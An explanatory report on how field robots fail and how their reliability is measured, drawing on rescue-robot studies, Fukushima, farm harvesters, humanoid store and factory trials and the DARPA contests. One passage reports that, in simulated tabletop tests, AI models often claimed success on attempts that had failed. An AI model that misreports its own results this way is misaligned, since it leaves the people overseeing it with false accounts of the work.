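# Robot failures in the field and the timeline for autonomous robots

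## What does it mean for a robot to work on its own, and how is its reliability measured?

Field robotics is the use of robots outside factories and laboratories, in places that haven't been set up for them. Field robots pick fruit, inspect pipelines, search collapsed buildings, carry food along pavements and, more recently, tidy kitchens. IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026), a monthly column from an international society of robotics engineers, describes how robots have moved from factory cages into hospitals, construction sites, museums, restaurants and public roads.

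A welding arm in a car plant welds the same joint thousands of times. Engineers chose the lighting, the position of the car body and the path of the arm, and a fence keeps people out. A robot in a stranger's kitchen has none of these advantages. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, points out that a company can design a factory around its robots and keep it stable, whereas a home changes constantly as the owner buys new pans or moves the furniture. On a farm, the light, the mud and the position of every fruit differ from one hour to the next. Roboticists call a setting unstructured when its layout, objects, surfaces or people vary in ways the robot's makers did not fix in advance.

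### Who controls the robot

A *scripted* robot repeats movements that a programmer set in advance. A car factory's welding arm is usually scripted. If the car body arrives five centimetres out of place, a purely scripted arm makes the same movements anyway and misses the joint.

A person controls a *teleoperated* robot from a distance, typically watching through its cameras and moving its limbs with a joystick or a headset and hand controllers. The technique dates from the 1940s. Sometimes it makes up for autonomy the robot still lacks, but in telemedicine and disaster response the whole purpose is to let a person see and act somewhere else, according to the teaching site Robotics Through Science Fiction.

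A *supervised* robot chooses its own movements, and a person who is watching or on call steps in when it gets stuck. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows warehouse stock, works on its own but calls a person in the rare cases when it cannot handle an item.

An *autonomous* robot perceives, decides and acts throughout a task without a person controlling it. Rivière and Denain note that, by this standard, the large majority of industrial robots now in use are not autonomous.

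A robot can pass through several modes of operation in an hour. Murphy (2019), in *Introduction to AI Robotics*, uses the term traded control for when an operator hands control to the robot in the middle of a task. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers autonomously, but an employee must first bring it to the right spot. Whether Stretch is autonomous therefore depends on which part of the job is meant.

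### What a demonstration video can show

Viewers can rarely tell these modes apart on film. When The Wall Street Journal tested 1X's home robot NEO in October 2025, a person in another room was operating it with a headset and controllers. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) recounts that test and sorts ten promotional videos from six robot makers by what the makers say about how the robots were controlled. Figure, an American humanoid maker, claimed autonomy in three of the videos. One other video had partial labels, five had no statement about control, and Token Runner could not check the last.

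Makers have good reasons to use teleoperation, since recordings of a human operator become training data. Sanctuary AI's *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* states that people control the robots in most videos of the company's own series. Labels saying whether a robot is teleoperated became more common after Elon Musk released a video in January 2024 in which viewers could spot the teleoperator, as Gizmodo reported. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), the roboticist Dipam Patel sensibly advises doubting that a robot is autonomous unless its maker or a research paper explicitly says so.

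Even a video accurately labeled as autonomous may not show how reliable the robot is. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a clip may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot yet do, with cuts that hide pauses. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid that unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes without resets or human intervention. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports that Figure's film shows 61 consecutive actions, but that the company gave no error rates. The film shows that the robot can do the task, but footage chosen by the maker cannot establish how often it succeeds. Long uncut recordings are better evidence, and so are public contests, where the maker cannot pick which attempt the audience sees.

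### Four measures of reliability

Engineers mostly rely on four numbers.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures (MTBF) | Total operating time divided by the number of failures in it | How serious each failure was and how long the repair took |
| Availability | Time ready for work divided by scheduled time | Whether the work came out right, and how much help it took |
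| Success rate | Attempts that met a stated standard divided by all attempts | Speed, partial progress, damage along the way |
| Interventions per hour | Human acts that rescue, correct or restart the robot, divided by scheduled hours | How long each act took, and the labour of people who only watch |

MTBF depends heavily on what the engineer counts as part of the robot. *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) compares manufacturers' claims of 40,000 to 100,000 hours for an industrial arm with research on whole robot cells, which include the arm and its conveyors, sensors and tools. The average cell ran for 87 minutes before it stopped and stood idle 12% of the time, which implies stops of about 12 minutes and an availability of 88%. The robot itself caused only a fifth of the stops. Sickler's company sold monitoring software for such cells and so had an interest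 in the bad news, but the distinction between arm and cell still matters. A claim of 40,000 hours for the arm does not mean that a factory can expect four years without a stoppage.

Availability can also mislead because it doesn't account for human help. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) describes a laboratory robot that stays powered throughout a shift while a person repeatedly rescues its samples. Its availability could be excellent even though it does little useful work on its own.

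Research papers usually report a robot's success rate, which is less clear-cut than it looks. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, then set the cup down and tipped it over. Three of the researchers watched, and two called it a failure and one a success. The team also tested three policies on flipping a pancake and serving it on a plate. A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. One policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it flipped the pancake every time and nearly always went wrong when lifting it afterwards, which an engineer would want to know and couldn't learn from the 17% success rate.

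Interventions per hour is the measure closest to what an employer pays for, provided testers also record how many minutes the operator spent and why each intervention was needed. Success rates depend on how testers score attempts in which a person stepped in. When Figure reported 56% success in unfamiliar homes in September 2026, it counted any attempt that needed a human intervention for safety as a failure. A company that counted such attempts as successes if the task was finished would report a higher rate for the same robot.

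The word "failure" can mean a pause, a rescue, damage or an injury. Suppose a robot works an eight-hour shift in which it pauses 20 times and recovers without help, needs a person to free it three times, and breaks one plate. Counting every event gives a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 20 minutes. Counting only the rescues and the plate gives two hours, and counting only the plate gives eight. All three figures are correct, so the MTBFs of two robots are comparable only if they count the same kinds of events as failures.

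### Long tasks and second tries

Most useful jobs have many steps, so small error rates compound. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 61 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 54% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 90% |

A robot that gets 99% of steps right will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To finish it 90% of the time, the robot needs a per-step success rate of 0.9 to the power 1/100, or about 99.9%. That increase of less than one percentage point requires a tenfold cut in errors.

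The middle column matches Figure's dishwasher film if each of the 61 actions counts as one step. A robot with a 95% success rate per action would complete the sequence about once in 23 attempts, while one with a 99% rate would complete it more than half the time. Either robot could produce one successful film, so the film isn't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

This calculation assumes that any failed step ruins the task, which is too harsh. People fumble constantly and try again. The Shanghai team adds two quantities to the formula: *d*, the probability that the robot notices a failed step, and *r*, the probability that one attempt at recovery then works. Each step now succeeds with probability

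*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *r*.

If a robot completes 99% of steps on the first try (*p*), notices 90% of its failures (*d*) and repairs 80% of those it notices (*r*), its per-step success rate rises to 99.72%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 76%. Adding recovery can improve reliability more than reducing errors. In the team's example of 50 steps at 98% each, halving the error rate raises success from 36% to 61%, while adding recovery at the same *d* and *r* raises it to 76%. However, unnoticed failures limit how much recovery can help. Even if every repair worked, a robot that completed 99% of steps on the first try but overlooked one failure in ten would still fail about 10% of its 100-step tasks.

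*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well retries work on 40 simulated tabletop tasks, and it separates *slips* from *traps*. A slip is a small error of execution, such as a missed grasp, and repeating the action usually fixes it. In a trap, the plan itself is wrong. If a lock opens only anticlockwise, a robot that turns the key clockwise will fail on every try. On the tasks where the scene resets after a failure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model that controlled the simulated arm through software commands, succeeded 45% of the time on the first try. At that rate, at least one of three independent tries would succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.55³). When the model started each retry with no memory of the last, it reached only 62%. Traps would explain the shortfall, because the model failed some tasks repeatedly and so its tries were not independent. When it remembered its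 earlier tries, it reached 86%. Each reset in the simulation stands for a person rearranging the scene, so in a real home that 86% would include human help.

The same experiments cast doubt on high values of *d*. On two tasks where the failure was hard to see, the models reported success in 85% of their failed attempts. On one of these tasks, a model left cubes on a transparent lid and reported that they were in the box. In about half of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at tasks with several logged subgoals, a later movement undid something already finished. The simple formula does not allow for this because it assumes that steps are independent. Wear and a shared calibration error also violate this assumption.

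A robot gets only one try at some steps. If it drops a glass and the glass breaks, it cannot try again. A humanoid that falls downstairs may damage itself, the stairs or a person. In the Shanghai team's laboratory examples, nobody can unmix the wrong reagent, and a robot that repeats a transfer because the confirmation was lost may double a dose. For such steps *r* is zero and only *p* counts. If five of the 100 steps are irreversible and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task can succeed at most about 95% of the time, even if the robot recovers from every other failure. The practical response is to check before acting, but this takes time, which none of these formulas include.

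### What 20 perfect trials prove

Testers rarely run a robot thousands of times. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that robot hardware is expensive and that the scene has to be reset between real-world trials. So a typical reliability claim is based on a few dozen attempts, and sometimes all of them succeed.

The rule of three, a standard statistical result, gives an upper bound on a robot's failure rate after *n* trials in a row without a failure. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*. With any higher failure rate, a run of that length without a failure would happen less than one time in 20.

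For 20 perfect trials, the shortcut gives an upper bound of 15% on the failure rate, and the exact formula gives 13.9%. For 50 perfect trials, the exact bound is 5.8%. A robot that works half the time would succeed 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts, so 20 successes are strong evidence against a failure rate that high, but they don't rule out a rate of one in eight. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing the 99.9% success rate per step that a long task needs takes about 3,000. The rule also applies to operating time if failures arrive at a steady rate. An hour of work without a rescue shows only that the mean time between rescues is probably above 20 minutes.

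Comparing two robots takes even more trials. A tester needs about 356 trials of each to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one, according to *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026). Over 20 trials, a gap that size may be due to chance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a method that reduces the number of trials by grading partial progress. It settles in 18 trials a difference that would take 80 with a plain yes or no.

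All these bounds assume that the trials are independent and that the test conditions match the conditions of use. Twenty attempts in one afternoon share the same light, the same camera position and often the same cup. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the tester tried, so 20 successes with one cup count as a single case. Kress-Gazit and colleagues saw how much the surroundings can matter when they retested a shirt-folding policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. The robot, the policy and the shirt's starting positions were the same, but the laboratory had been reorganised in between, and the policy failed all eight times. If its true success rate had still been 65%, eight failures in a row would happen in only about two of every 10,000 such retests.

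## How often do robots fail in daily field use, and what fails?

The best early counts of robot breakdowns in the field come from Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy at the University of South Florida. They studied whether ground robots would last in the collapsed buildings and street fighting where rescue teams and armies wanted to send them in place of people. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) covers two years of failure records from 13 robots of seven models. On average, a robot ran for eight hours between failures and was ready for work less than half the time.

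*Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) extended the records to 15 robots and three years. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) pooled ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs). One covered the robots that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001, and another followed 13 robots in regular use over two years. An evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base, ran the other eight as field tests.

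| Study | Data | MTBF | Availability | Main sources of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Murphy, 2003 | 13 robots, two years | 8 hours | Below 50% | Platform 42% (field robots), control system 29% |
| Carlson and colleagues, 2004 | 15 robots, three years | 24 hours | 54% | Control system 32%, then the platform |
| Carlson and Murphy, 2005 | 10 studies, 15 models | 6 to 20 hours | Not pooled | Effectors 50% in one study, control system 54% in another |

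The platform is the robot's body and running gear. An effector is any part the robot uses to move or to act on something else, such as a track, a motor or a gripper. The control system includes the onboard computer, its software and the operator's handheld unit. The shares differ too much between studies for any of them to serve as a general rule, but moving parts and control systems rank highest in each. Carlson and Murphy also named short wireless range and too little bandwidth for the video the operator steers by as common causes of failure.

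The range of 6 to 20 hours depends partly on what the testers counted as a failure, as Carlson notes in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), a master's thesis on the same data. Even 20 hours is low. In the 1997 PANTHER study, one of the military sources, testers logged 35 failures in 32 days.

MTBF and availability together give a rough idea of how long repairs took. If both count the same hours, availability equals MTBF divided by the sum of MTBF and the average time out of service per failure. The 2003 figures then imply more than eight hours out of service for every eight hours of work. In 2004, robots failed a third as often but were still unavailable nearly half the time, which implies about 20 hours out of service per failure.

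If failures occur at a steady rate, a robot's chance of working *t* hours without one is e^(−*t*/MTBF), where MTBF is the mean time between failures. A rescue robot with an MTBF of eight hours would complete a two-hour search without failing 78% of the time, but an eight-hour shift only 37% of the time. With an MTBF of 24 hours, it would complete the eight-hour shift without failing 72% of the time. These estimates are rough, because Carlson and colleagues found that the time between failures and the time to repair both varied widely, and they warned against using their averages to predict future failures.

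### Sorting a failure by cause, repair and effect

Carlson's thesis also sets out a taxonomy built from 44 representative failures in 13 studies. It sorts each failure by its cause, whether the crew could repair it in the field, and its effect on the task.

Robot failures have either physical or human causes. A physical failure lies in the robot's effectors, sensors, control system, power supply or communications. A human failure lies in the design or in how a person operated the robot. Operating errors are either slips or mistakes. An operator who means to press "stop" but hits "reverse" has made a slip. Driving down a slope after misreading it as safe is a mistake, because the operator carried out the plan as intended but the plan was wrong. Slips were more common than mistakes in the failures that Carlson examined. Xie and colleagues draw much the same distinction, between slips and traps,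 for the robot's own errors in the simulated tabletop tasks.

A failure is field repairable if a crew could fix it in favourable conditions with the equipment that normally travels with the robot. This definition comes from the 2004 follow-up paper, as reported by EmbeddedRelated, a website for electronics engineers. A failure either ends the task or makes the robot do it worse.

The loss of Quince shows how the scheme works. Quince was a tracked Japanese rescue robot that surveyed the wrecked reactor buildings at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in 2011. That October, its communication cable failed inside the Unit 2 building, and the operators lost contact and had to leave it on the third floor. Under the scheme, this was a physical failure of the communications system that ended the mission. Repairability is harder to classify because nobody could safely reach the robot, and the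 formal definition ignores access. By that definition the fault was field repairable, since a technician could probably have replaced the cable quickly on a workbench.

Most failures in the early studies were minor, but they still stopped the work. Carlson found that crews could repair two-thirds of failures in the field, in the studies that recorded this. In another data set, 94% of failures halted the task until someone made a repair. These robots needed a person with tools nearby, which is acceptable on an army test range but impossible inside a reactor.

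### Robots inside the Fukushima reactors

Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has been sending in remotely operated machines ever since, because the radiation would kill or injure people. The best-known setbacks are these:

| Date | Reactor | Machine | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
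| October 2011 | Unit 2 | Quince | Communication cable failed | Lost in the building |
| April 2015 | Unit 1 | Shape-changing crawler | Stuck after about 10 metres | Operators cut the cable and left it |
| February 2017 | Unit 2 | Cleaning robot | Camera picture darkened in the radiation after about two hours | Operators pulled it out |
| February 2017 | Unit 2 | Scorpion, a tracked survey robot | One track jammed, probably on debris | Operators cut the cable and left it |
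| August 2024 | Unit 2 | Telescoping retrieval device | Workers had lined up the push pipes in the wrong order | TEPCO postponed the attempt |
| September 2024 | Unit 2 | The same device | Cameras stopped sending pictures | Workers replaced the cameras |

Despite the radiation at the site, the three lost robots in the table fit Carlson's ordinary categories. One lost its link to the operators and two could not move. The most visible radiation damage was to cameras. The 2024 pipe error was a human failure, since the crew knew the right order and did not follow it. Other robots completed their tasks. In July 2017, for example, a small swimming robot photographed what appeared to be melted fuel in the flooded Unit 3 and came back out.

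The hardest task has been removing any fuel. In 2019 a probe gripped and moved some of the deposits at the bottom of Unit 2, but others looked much harder to deal with (Marcus, 2026, *A telescoping robot retrieves fuel debris*). In November 2024, more than 13 years after the accident, a telescoping device recovered a piece barely larger than a grain of rice. It took a second sample in 2025.

*TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that about 0.9 grams of debris has been removed from the Fukushima plant so far. The three damaged reactors hold 880 tons, according to *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026), so robots have removed roughly one billionth of the debris.

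On 2 October 2026 TEPCO began to insert a much larger robotic arm into Unit 2. Jin (2026), in *На аварийной «Фукусиме-1» в реактор запустили 22-метровую роботизированную «руку»*, reports that the arm is 22 metres long. For about half a year it will cut away rails and cables with high-pressure water jets and collect images and 3D data for engineers to use in designing the next machines, but it will not retrieve any debris. Jiji Press reports that TEPCO expects to resume debris removal in 2027 and to collect several grams.

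At Fukushima, robots have been more successful at inspecting than at grasping. In March 2026, TEPCO flew small drones inside Unit 3's containment vessel 21 times. From the footage, its engineers concluded that molten fuel had apparently burned a hole up to three metres wide through the pressure vessel's 14-centimetre-thick steel floor, according to Kommersant's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026). TEPCO now hopes to remove debris through that hole. Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, gives fiscal 2037 as the planned date for large-scale retrieval there.

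People have controlled these machines throughout, so the Fukushima record contains little evidence about how well robots make decisions on their own. That may change, because the Japanese government and TEPCO plan a consortium with manufacturers, universities and AI start-ups to develop AI-controlled robots. Kim lists survey drones and pipe-cutting arms among the candidates. The economy ministry intends to set aside about 400 billion yen. Better software could reduce the hours operators spend steering, but it wouldn't have freed Scorpion's track.

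### A pepper-picking robot

A farm robot can fail at its task repeatedly even when nothing on it is broken. One of the better documented cases is SWEEPER, a robot that picks sweet peppers. It has an industrial arm with a camera and a cutting tool, mounted on a cart that drives itself along the heating pipes between the rows. *Development of a sweet pepper harvesting robot* (Arad, Balendonck and colleagues, 2020) reports a four-week test of the robot on 262 fruits in a commercial greenhouse.

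The pepper-harvesting robot SWEEPER picked 61% of the fruits when the crop suited it best, and 18% in the crop as the grower normally kept it. The average picking cycle lasted 24 seconds, about half of it spent moving the cart and setting down the fruit. If every attempt took that long, the robot would have missed a pepper about once a minute in the favourable crop and about twice a minute in the ordinary one. A count of breakdowns alone would leave out nearly all of these misses.

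The difference between 61% and 18% came from the plants. Peppers grow in clusters, behind leaves and close to the stem, so the camera often cannot see the whole fruit and the cutter has no clear path to its stalk. *Performance Evaluation of a Harvesting Robot for Sweet Pepper* (Bac, Hemming and colleagues, 2017) reported the same effect with an earlier robot. Simplifying the crop raised harvest success from 6% to 26% with one gripper and from 2% to 33% with another.

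Growers can respond by choosing varieties whose fruit hangs in the open, or by paying workers to strip leaves before the robot arrives. Both make the greenhouse more like a factory, and the second uses some of the labour the robot was meant to save. An older survey gives little reason to think peppers are a special case. *Harvesting Robots for High-value Crops* (Bac, van Henten and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 50 projects and found an average harvest success of 66%, with no improvement over three decades and no robot on the market. Robot vision has advanced a lot since then, so these figures are a baseline and a poor guide to the best picking robots of 2026.

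### Six robots in a Shanghai convenience store

In the most informative recent test of working humanoids, the Chinese maker AGIBOT put six of its Genie G2 robots to work in an open convenience store in Shanghai for 24 hours, starting at 10 a.m. on 2 November 2026, and streamed the shift live. The G2 has a humanlike upper body on a wheeled base, so it does not have to balance on legs. Inspectors tried to make the robots fail. They asked for sugar-free Coke to see whether a robot would confuse it with regular Coke, put obstacles in the way, and shook a container while a robot was trying to take food from it (TechSpot, *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store*, 2026).

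AGIBOT reported 1,730 completed tasks. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) gives the breakdown by robot:

| Job | Tasks in 24 hours | AGIBOT's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 | Passed |
| Fetching and handing over orders | 369 | Passed |
| Patrolling and restocking shelves | 277 | Failed: too slow and too passive |
| Making coffee | 147 | Passed |
| Clearing tables | 128 | Failed: left its route and the store |
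| Serving hot food | 126 | Passed, though it sometimes dropped corn cobs |

TechSpot counts the 683 greetings among the 1,730 tasks. The other five robots did the remaining 1,047, or about nine per robot per hour. The coffee robot made about six cups an hour. These workloads are modest, although a store has fewer customers to serve at night.

The two robots that failed did so in different ways. The cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin during the night shift, left its planned route and drove out of the store. The reports do not mention a broken part. Its makers had apparently not prepared it for this situation, and it neither solved the problem nor stopped and waited. In Carlson's taxonomy this is a control-system failure that ended the task, the same class as a frozen computer, although a frozen computer would have left the robot in place. The restocking robot is harder to classify.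 It rarely started a job on its own and could not keep up with sales, but it kept working, so a log of breakdowns would have shown no failures.

Ren Guanghui, a vice president of AGIBOT's research centre, told Gasgoo that the company chose a store over a factory because jobs in a store get in each other's way. A robot restocking a shelf may block the pickup counter and delay a string of deliveries. Ren said that AGIBOT tracked first-attempt success, human takeovers, recovery time and availability. These are the right things to track, but the published results are mostly task counts. TechSpot points out that the results don't show whether any robot needed charging, maintenance or human help during the 24 hours.

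Without the number of takeovers, nobody outside AGIBOT can calculate a mean time between failures (MTBF). Six robots working for 24 hours accumulate 144 robot-hours. They would have failed about 18 times at the eight-hour MTBF of 2003, and about six times at the 24-hour MTBF of 2004. The live broadcast is better evidence than a promotional film, and AGIBOT publicly gave two of its own robots a failing result.

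### An eight-hour shift at Xiaomi

A day after AGIBOT's shift began, the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi released a video of humanoids working an eight-hour shift in its electric-car factory. The robots moved side covers for the centre console from storage bins to racks. A car factory isn't a field setting, so the shift is mainly evidence about endurance. The robots met the full day's production requirement and corrected their own errors, according to Xiaomi's account in Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026). *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) adds that two humanoids reportedly did the work alongside other mobile robots, and that Xiaomi claims no person intervened.

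Xiaomi did not publish the number of parts sorted or the success rate for the shift, according to Maxam, citing the news site Electrek. It had published success rates for shorter trials. In March, a humanoid succeeded 90.2% of the time over three hours at fitting self-tapping nuts on both sides of a part, and kept to the line's 76-second cycle, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026). By July, the success rate at the nut station had reached 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026).

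If a robot makes one attempt in each 76-second cycle, it fails about every 13 minutes at a 90.2% success rate and about once an hour at 98%. At the same pace, a human worker at 99% fails about every two hours. Xiaomi cut the failure rate at this station to about a fifth of its earlier level in four months, which is fast progress on one task.

But the November shift was a different task, so the 98% figure does not apply to it. Xiaomi's July success rate for sorting side covers was 90%. Robots with a 90% success rate could still complete a shift without human help if they notice most of their failed grasps and try again. That would fit Xiaomi's emphasis on error correction. It would also be an advance on July, when human intervention was still necessary, according to Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*.

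Two robots that work an eight-hour shift without an intervention log 16 robot-hours. By the rule of three, this shows only that the mean time between interventions is probably above 5.3 hours, just below the bottom of the range that Carlson and Murphy published for the robots of 20 years earlier, though the true figure may be far higher. To show that it exceeds 24 hours, Xiaomi would need about 72 robot-hours in a row without help, with every shift on the record. Its chief executive, Lei Jun, said in March that the mean time between failures was steadily improving, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026). eWEEK's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock* noted that the company had not at that time disclosed uptime or how often operators stepped in.

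Some robots have run for longer. *Люди так не могут* (Jin, 2026) reports that an AGIBOT G2 worked for almost three days without a break on a tablet production line in June. *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that in 2025 AGIBOT's A2-W robots moved more than 800 boxes per shift between assembly stations. These were repetitive factory jobs, and Ren says that in factories a robot that perfects a single motion can mostly do what the employer needs.

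Few humanoids work in manufacturing or logistics. Gasgoo cites a count by the market research firm Counterpoint of more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Over 60% went to entertainment, commercial performances, education and data collection. Manufacturing received 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total. There is little public information on how humanoids hold up at work, partly because so few have been used for it.

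### Batteries, heat and worn parts

Battery life still limits how long a humanoid can work without stopping. During the Xiaomi shift, the robots charged after 3 hours 2 minutes and again after 6 hours 3 minutes, or about once every three hours, according to a post on a Japanese blogging site that Maxam cites. EmbeddedRelated's design advice for small ground robots treats two hours as an adequate run time and recommends standard, interchangeable battery packs. A fixed factory arm runs on wall power and doesn't have this problem. For a mobile robot, the interruptions are at least predictable if the battery runs down on time, and the employer can manage them with a charging schedule, a spare pack or a spare robot, all of which add to the cost.

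Wear is less predictable, and a shift of 8 or 24 hours is too short to reveal much of it. Fixed industrial arms give some idea of what to expect. In the factory cells that Sickler described, the robot itself caused a fifth of the stops. The Robot Report adds that a quarter of those stops involved a broken part, such as a gear or a bearing. That is about one stop in 20, but these take much longer to fix than the others. A welding arm is also a mature product with a handful of joints, bolted to the floor, while a humanoid has dozens of joints and has to carry its own motors, battery and computer.

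Hands and forearms appear to be the weak point. Figure's Figure 02 humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant for more than 1,250 hours, and the forearm was the hardware that failed most, according to the company's report *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025). Engineers had packed motors, electronics and cables into a space the size of a human forearm, where heat is hard to remove, and the constant motion of the wrist strained the wiring. For the next model, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. Hardware faults also affected the Atlas humanoids at DARPA's disaster contest a decade earlier. AGIBOT's and Xiaomi's reported results don't cover motor temperature, joint wear or hand repairs, so outsiders cannot tell whether their robots have the same problem.

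### Which of the old causes remain

Lost communication has declined the most as a cause of failure, at least in shops and factories. A person steered the robots of 2004 by video, so a weak signal stopped them. A robot that runs its policy on its own computer can keep working when the signal drops, and needs the link mainly to call for help. Signals are still weak behind the thick walls of a reactor, which is one reason many Fukushima robots trail a cable that can snag.

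Control systems are still among the most common sources of failure, but the type of fault has changed. Carlson and Murphy reported unstable control systems, while the cleaning robot in Shanghai seems to have had a stable one that made bad decisions. This kind of fault is harder to catch because a robot that is still moving may pass its own diagnostics and look fine to the people supervising it.

Effectors also still fail, though the problems have shifted from tracks to hands. The complaint that engineers design and test robots for a narrow range of conditions still applies too. SWEEPER's success rate fell by more than half when leaves were in the way, and a full bin was enough to send a robot out of a shop. People also still make mistakes. As robots steer themselves more, fewer of these mistakes will happen at the joystick, but people still assemble, charge and set up the machines, and mistakes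 at that stage can have serious consequences, as the pipes at Fukushima showed.

The largest change would be that robots recover from failures without a person's help. Carlson found that 94% of failures in one data set halted the task, and the robot then waited for a person to repair it. Xiaomi claims that its robots detected their own errors and kept working for a whole shift. If counts of human takeovers over several hundred hours confirm this, an employer could tolerate a fairly high rate of small failures, because most would no longer need a technician.

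## What went wrong at DARPA's disaster and underground robot contests?

Companies rarely publish how often people have to rescue their robots, or why. Better records exist for robots in two contests held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The DARPA Robotics Challenge ended in June 2015 on a mock disaster site, and the Subterranean Challenge of 2018 to 2021 sent teams of robots into tunnels, basements and caves. Many competitors later wrote detailed accounts of what went wrong.

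### The disaster course

The Finals of the Robotics Challenge took place in California over two days. Each team had one run a day, with a limit of one hour and eight tasks worth a point each. The robot had to:

1. drive a small utility vehicle to the site
2. get out of the vehicle
3. open a door and go through it
4. turn a valve
5. cut into a wall with a drill
6. do a surprise task, such as pushing down a switch
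7. cross either tilted cinder blocks or a patch of debris
8. climb a flight of stairs

DARPA deliberately limited the radio link between the robots and their remote operators. The operators had full communications in some zones, including the drive and the area in front of the stairs, but the only link meant to stay available everywhere carried about 9,600 bits per second. At that rate, a 100-kilobyte photograph takes 83 seconds to arrive, so a robot that could do part of a task by itself lost less time.

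For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams how much autonomy they had used and what had caused their errors, then compared the answers with video of the runs. No robot was fully autonomous or fully teleoperated. Typically, an operator marked the valve or drill in a camera image, the software worked out its exact position and size, and the robot carried out a plan that engineers had written for that task. Legged robots kept their own balance and planned their own steps, which the operator could adjust.

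These reports were voluntary, and Atkeson's own team competed. The paper gives no count of how often each cause occurred, so it is better evidence about the kinds of failure than about their frequency.

### What the teams reported

Operator error was the most common problem. Each of the top six teams made a major one that led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a reset, in which a person had to physically help the robot. Atkeson and colleagues had expected the robots to be the problem, but after the contest they believed it was the operators. People made mistakes under pressure even after months of practice.

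Time pressure caused operators to make mistakes, but Atkeson and colleagues found no robot that had fallen because it was moving too fast. Carnegie Mellon University was involved in two teams that worked at very different speeds. One used CHIMP, a tracked robot that was not supposed to fall, and its operators tried to go as fast as possible. CHIMP fell, and its two runs were very different. The other team, WPI-CMU, which Carnegie Mellon formed with Worcester Polytechnic Institute, used a two-legged humanoid and went so slowly that it finished its first run only about 30 seconds before the time limit. Its robot never fell. Too much caution could also hurt. IHMC, a Florida research institute, found that its robot walked faster and fell less often once its operators stopped treating every fall as a catastrophe.

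Small differences from the practice course disrupted behaviours that teams had tested for months. KAIST, the South Korean university that won the Finals, had problems because the drill bit there was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The robot from the Japanese team AIST-NEDO misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell as it came off the rough terrain. CHIMP had trouble with changes in friction. WPI-CMU had to adjust settings that had long been stable, possibly because its robot was running on its battery for the first time. Learned behaviours can be just as fragile. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that their shirt-folding policy stopped working after the laboratory was reorganised.

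Software bugs also caused falls or poor performance for IHMC, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and WPI-CMU, even though all three had tested at length in simulation and on real robots in replicas of the course. One bug helped cause IHMC's robot to fall on the stairs on the first day. Atkeson and colleagues doubt that more simulation or formal proofs of correctness would have helped much, because both rely on a model of the robot. Their own models had been wrong about things such as leaking hydraulic oil, dust, heat, bending limbs and slipping feet.

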